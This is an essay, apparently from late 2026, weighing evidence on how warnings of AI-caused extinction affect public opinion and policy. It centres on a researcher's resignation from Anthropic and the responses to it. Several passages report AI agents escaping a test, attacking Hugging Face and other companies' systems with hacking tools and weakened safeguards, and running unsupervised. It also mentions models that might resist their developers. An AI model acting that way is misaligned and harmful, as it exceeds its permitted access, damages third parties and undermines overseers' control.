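The AI experts in Field's reading experiment hardly changed their opinions, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Field suggests that experts may be defensive about their views. They may also have heard the arguments before, or found them weak. One complained that the reading relied on extrapolating past improvements in computing. Readers found Stuart Russell's warning more convincing than those by the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. But the passages also differed in argument and style, so this doesn't show that a respected messenger makes a warning more persuasive. Testing that would require giving different people the same passage attributed to different authors.

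Members of the public changed their views more in an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, readers had a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Their views on AI replacing workers hardly changed, and the results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

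That last result is surprising, since loss of control is central to most warnings about extinction. The questions may help explain it. Hou and colleagues used different sets of questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after participants read the articles, and every participant got the sets in the same order. Any change in the answers could therefore be partly due to the different questions. The more negative view of AI's effect on society is better evidence because it comes from a single question that didn't change, though the analysis still had no comparison group.

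The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' opinions. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said, for example, that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. This null result is useful because critics often say that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. However, the articles weren't warnings, and describing an AI as wanting to survive might have more effect in an argument about extinction.

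### Which warnings make people want to act

A warning can change someone's opinion without making them do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

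Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could give a whole theme a low score. The mental health messages scored poorly mainly because people disliked one about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real. The method also measures only which messages people prefer, not whether any of them would lead people to act, and people are not always good at predicting what will motivate them. LSE's *how climate movements can use social media* describes climate research in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent ones worked better when researchers tried different messages on 350,000 people.

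A later randomised trial had a broadly similar result to the American test. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder.

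The two studies disagree about jobs. Jobs came first in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not test an environmental theme, but well behind environmental harms in Social Change Lab's study, which took place in a different country. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people care a great deal about their jobs but tend to see retraining as their own responsibility, not as a political matter. Both studies put extinction last, which is more convincing than either result alone, though advocates were involved in both. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other issues, and Social Change Lab designed its research to help campaigners.

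Over a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest. Signing a petition during a survey is also easy. The lab acknowledged in its Manifund funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a real campaign.

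### Fear, resignation and how long the effects last

Extinction warnings came last in the ranking, but they might still make people a little more willing to act, only less so than other warnings do. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that they put people off. They cite psychological research suggesting that reminders of death make people defensive, so that they avoid or reject the message. They also argue that people struggle to imagine exponential growth and to engage with dangers that don't relate to their own lives.

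Their message test can't distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that people don't think extinction is likely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and it makes sense to put more effort into a problem that seems more likely. People also worry about many things that don't affect them personally. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Travis M., 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

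Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that fear of mass death has changed public opinion before, citing *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. They explain this exception by noting that many viewers remembered bombed cities or had at least seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, warnings about AI extinction may fail to persuade people more because the threat doesn't seem real than because it is frightening.

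Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) gives some support to this idea. The company, which tests political and commercial messages, had planned to start with people's present concerns about AI and move from there to catastrophe. Its focus groups found catastrophe plausible only after they heard about a real case of harm, the incident involving Hugging Face. But the company also changed its script in the same round to admit that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it did not assign people to versions at random. The real case, the admission or differences between the groups could therefore explain the result.

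There is very little direct evidence on resignation. At the Harvard event, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, which one would not expect from people who had given up. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and people who choose to attend such an event may be less prone to resignation than most. The loss of confidence in safety testing that Hou and colleagues observed could lead people either to demand stricter rules or to conclude that nothing will work.

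We also know very little about how long any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, Field, and Hou and colleagues measured opinions in the same session as the warning, and none reports surveying participants again weeks later. YouGov found that Americans were about as concerned about extinction in spring 2026 as in 2023, after three years of public warnings. This may be because the effects usually fade, because most people never heard the warnings, or because other news about AI reassured them.

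## How these expectations have shaped the debate

In September 2026 a warning about extinction reached a far larger audience than any experiment has, but there was no comparison group. The public record shows what companies, politicians and voters did afterwards, but not what they would have done without the warning. A good deal of what they did was already under way.

### A resignation and the replies to it

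On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted more fear in private than in the press.

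The Anthropic researcher who quit had a narrower complaint than many summaries suggest. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the work fake.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence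 arising from recursive self-improvement, a qualification that many retellings left out.

Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most figures for p(doom) because it is for a specific outcome and period. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) compares it with the 10% chance that the typical AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave to a disaster caused by losing control of AI. The numbers are close, but the survey question was much broader. Hubinger's figure is far above the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median of 2% for a lesser catastrophe by 2050.

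Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, according to Semafor. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

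Anthropic officially replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson also called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models together. OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted that passage two days before Coxon resigned.

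Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. He warned that swarms of rogue agents might take over the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) found that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) argued that Amodei should go further, noting his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

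### Why this warning spread

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Some reports treated the number of views as the number of people who saw the post, but one person can view a post several times.

The message was not new, and paddo attributes the difference to the replies. Colleagues had mostly met earlier resignations with silence, but this time the person in charge of the problem agreed in public and gave a number. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, adds that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong.

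Anger about data centres had also made the audience more receptive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026 and had hardened by September, largely over electricity bills. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so the backlash alone doesn't explain why Coxon's audience was more than a hundred times as large as Sharma's.

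Some of the media coverage was also planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, was on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, calls this opportunistic coordination rather than a mass political campaign, and says nobody involved expected such a response. Arranging an interview before resigning is normal and can't by itself produce 169 million views.

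Luck may partly explain the size of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. Small accidents, such as who shares a post first, can start one. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right or more credible than Sharma. With only one case on this scale, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

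### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a planned initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. A product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, and investors may pay more for shares in the company that makes it. Critics also suspect that the leading companies want regulation that would burden smaller rivals. *Against credulous AI hype*, an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that when Anthropic announced a powerful model without releasing it, the company may have been building excitement before the share sale about a model that wasn't ready.

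Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which might also benefit if investors came to think AI was more powerful. But accusing a company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise its share price, and giving up Anthropic equity just before the offering could have cost him a lot of money.

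His answer doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic. The best evidence that such people are sincere is how long they and their colleagues have been giving these warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote it years before he had a popular product to sell. The companies also don't all treat fear as good for sales. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", and that OpenAI's positive message would win.

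The evidence is mixed on the suspicion that AI companies warn of danger to win strict rules that keep out competitors. Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. A company seeking strict rules would be unlikely to do this, but a company that believed its own warnings might not do it either. The lobbying therefore weakens the original suspicion but supports a better criticism, that companies warn about the danger and then resist binding limits.

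Lambert thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share his views, though perhaps not a majority. He also thinks many of them are out of touch, especially at Anthropic, and says they work with "a religious energy". They have often been right about AI's progress when others were not, but he argues that this doesn't make them right about extinction, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing.

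### A danger without a described route

Coxon's posts did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Forlini complains that they offered no proof and no examples specific enough for regulators to act on. She cites the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that general fear would lead to terrible policy. Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, since he had revealed no private information about either company's conduct.

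Coxon partly conceded the last point. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. In later interviews he made the warning more vivid but did not explain how the danger would come about. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he compared the development of AI to the *Terminator* films.

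The posts are therefore good evidence of what some people inside the companies believe, which colleagues confirmed, but they add almost nothing to the evidence on whether an AI could or would kill everyone. That argument is too long for seven posts, and fuller versions exist, but Coxon asked readers to rely on the judgement of insiders, which most readers cannot check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

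The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, tried to work out what the insiders were afraid of. An AI agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarming results. The agents behind the summer's hacking incidents differed in four ways: they had hacking tools, their language models had lost the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, few checks limited what they could do, and they ran for long periods unsupervised. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He doubts such agents could ever become superintelligent, but he thinks they could do great harm and that companies should stop building them. He believes stopping would cost the companies almost nothing, because customers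 want other things.

Newport is right that these systems result from choices, and talk of AI "getting out of control" can make it sound as if nobody made them. But he was guessing at Hubinger's meaning, and Hubinger had said that he feared future superintelligence, not present models. Stopping would also mean giving up more than Newport suggests. Companies want agents that can do research for days without supervision, and OpenAI has made an automated researcher a central goal. They could drop the hacking tools more easily than the long, unsupervised runs. Newport and Coxon both want companies to stop racing towards superintelligence, though only Coxon thinks the companies might achieve it.

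### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Long before Coxon, critics objected that warnings about extinction take attention away from people AI is already hurting. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute quotes at length, warned that doomsday talk lets a small and similar group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk, while other communities have little say. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, said that open letters from industry leaders in effect determine who counts as an expert. The people building AI are the obvious ones to consult if the main danger is a future superintelligence, but people claiming benefits know things about the harm of biased decisions that engineers don't.

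The best reply is that people seem able to worry about both. In experiments, reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The September episode gives some further support. Americans were already unhappy about jobs, power bills and data centres, and those complaints probably helped Coxon's warning spread rather than being crowded out by it. Some remedies also address both kinds of risk. Outside testing of a model before release, for example, could show whether it tends to help fraudsters and whether it tends to resist its developers.

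That answers the claim about public concern better than the claim about who gets heard. Most of the people quoted in the first days worked or had worked at AI companies, which is the pattern Kak was describing, though it is hard to avoid when the story is about what those companies believe.

Lambert fears a different kind of crowding out. He thinks cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI-assisted biological weapons deserve serious debate, but that the focus on extinction has pushed the AI community towards its extremes. People who want faster development can now dismiss every safety concern as "doomer" delusion, which makes it harder for people who worry about AI disasters but not about extinction to be taken seriously. This effect is plausible, and experiments that measure concern about a list of harms would not detect it.

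### Whether expecting superintelligence drives the race

Some critics think the belief that superintelligence is imminent helps create the danger that believers fear. Coxon accused Anthropic of this, writing that its staff understand the stakes but try to build superintelligence first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* describes a group of people in the industry who go to work each day because they think AI will kill everyone if they don't.

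The reasoning isn't foolish, but it depends on quantities that are easy to misjudge. Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to join the race. Let *w* be its chance of winning, *s* the amount by which its victory would reduce the risk of disaster compared with a rival's, and *d* the extra risk it creates by making everyone hurry. Joining lowers the total risk only if

*ws* > *d*.

With a 40% chance of winning and a ten-point safety advantage, the company makes the world safer only if its entry adds less than four points of risk. The company has to estimate all three numbers itself, and it has financial and personal reasons to favor itself. If three companies each enter because they consider themselves the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which would inflate the estimated safety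 advantage by making rivals look worse than they are.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, was more worried about *d*. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that no company had solved alignment, and that racing made it less likely anyone would do so in time. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar objection to an essay Amodei published in January 2026. He praised Amodei for alerting people to the risks, but complained that Amodei had essentially committed himself to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

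The opposing argument is that the race has simpler causes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in that January essay that AI could make "literally trillions of dollars per year", and called it such a glittering prize that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. Marks also named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building. Companies compete fiercely over products that nobody expects to end the world, so most of the competition would remain even if nobody feared extinction. Fear has also produced some restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. But the restraint has been limited. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated the hacking incidents,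 and that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

A warning like Coxon's combines the belief that superintelligence would be dangerous, which is a reason to slow down, with the belief that it is coming soon and will be overwhelmingly powerful, which is a reason for a government to want it before its enemies do. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and a general could read that as an argument for more funding. The *Nature* editorial made this point about national rivalry in 2023. Days before the resignation, President Trump passed over questions about safety and said of the contest with China, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). That suggests he had accepted that AI would be powerful but not that it would be dangerous.

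The claim that these expectations drive the AI race seems partly right. They help explain why Anthropic exists and why its staff stay, and they give governments a motive to compete. They are less convincing as the main cause, since money and ordinary rivalry would probably be enough to drive the race without them.

### Emergency measures and the cost of a false alarm

If superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, normal lawmaking may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace, a law that takes five years to pass could apply to technology that is no longer in use.

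*On AI Doom*, an essay from May 2026, uses Covid to argue for acting early. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, yet in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. Making up the shortfall would have cost perhaps $2 billion. The essay attributes the lack of preparation to a habit of judging how likely something is by how easily we can picture it. No serving politician had lived through a fast-spreading pandemic of that severity.

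The example works well for cheap precautions. Masks would have been useful in almost any epidemic, and buying too many would have wasted a modest sum. Outside testing, better security and compulsory reporting of incidents are similar. A ban on improving AI models would be more like closing the schools before anyone was ill, because it would delay medical research and the other benefits people hope to get from AI. Lambert worries that if an attack led to severe limits on models that anyone can download, organisations would lose tools they need to repair their own systems. A reader replied that attackers would use the same models and would need to find only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all.

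Sceptics also point out that warnings lose their force when predictions fail. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. According to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei's six-month timeline for rogue swarms ends in March 2027. If those dates pass without such events, many people will conclude that the whole subject was nonsense, and they may ignore a later warning with better evidence.

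Strictly speaking, that would be a mistake. Both men said "could", and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks survival is 90% likely. Precautions can also make a correct warning look foolish. *On AI Doom* notes that many people came to regard the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, as a hoax because so little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies had spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs, without which many systems would have failed.

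People who warn the public about AI know how it will interpret a risk estimate like 10%. Axios observes that inside an AI company the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. Those who expect superintelligence soon could protect their credibility by saying in advance which events would make them less worried, and by when. *AI 2027* comes closer to doing this than most forecasts.

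Short timelines therefore support some emergency measures better than others. They are a good reason to do quickly what would be worth doing anyway, and to prepare stricter limits that governments could impose at short notice. They are a weaker reason for costly and lasting restrictions, at least for someone who has to take the timelines on trust.

### An attack on Sam Altman's home

Early one morning in April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill the people inside, according to a criminal complaint. The bottle did not get past the driveway gate. *On AI Doom* reports that the suspect was carrying documents in which he said he believed AI companies were leading humanity to near-certain extinction.

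Violence over AI has also been linked to concerns other than extinction. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

Altman responded by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer called the violence morally wrong and useless, but noted that Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. One attack can't show how much such language contributes to violence. A great many people have heard these warnings, and nearly all who act on them do so by writing, voting or campaigning. The evidence doesn't justify presenting the danger as certain, and the attack gives public figures another reason not to do so.

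### Laws, elections and diplomacy

Political efforts to stop superintelligence began well before Coxon resigned. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The statement mentioned extinction, but also lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security, so people could sign it without thinking extinction was likely.

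The reaction to Coxon's posts was unusually fast and came from both American parties. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". A week later the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules and mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain the politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype, and that governments had to step in either way. Judging by the timing and content of these statements, the September warnings very likely prompted them.

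The evidence that the warnings led to the best-known bill is weaker. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders was already working on such legislation when Coxon posted, and *On AI Doom* had described him in May as pushing the issue of extinction. The posts didn't create the bill, though they gave it a larger audience.

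Complaints about everyday matters have had more concrete results. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres. The White House also intervened in June, when it used national security powers to force Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web.

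In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mainly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. Voters who backed a candidate because of electricity bills may have elected someone who will also vote to regulate superintelligence, so their votes could affect that policy even though fear of extinction did not motivate them.

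The September warnings probably did more to change how people saw Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, released another calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, much as Coxon had. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which had nothing to do with Coxon. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical about AI takeover, so the signatures show distrust of one company more clearly than fear of extinction.

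Diplomacy is the hardest case to judge. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The talks may have been a response to the warnings, but both governments had other reasons to hold them. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, and either country could mistake such an attack for a deliberate one by the other. Joe Biden and Xi had also agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Shenzhen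 talks extended this principle to all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.
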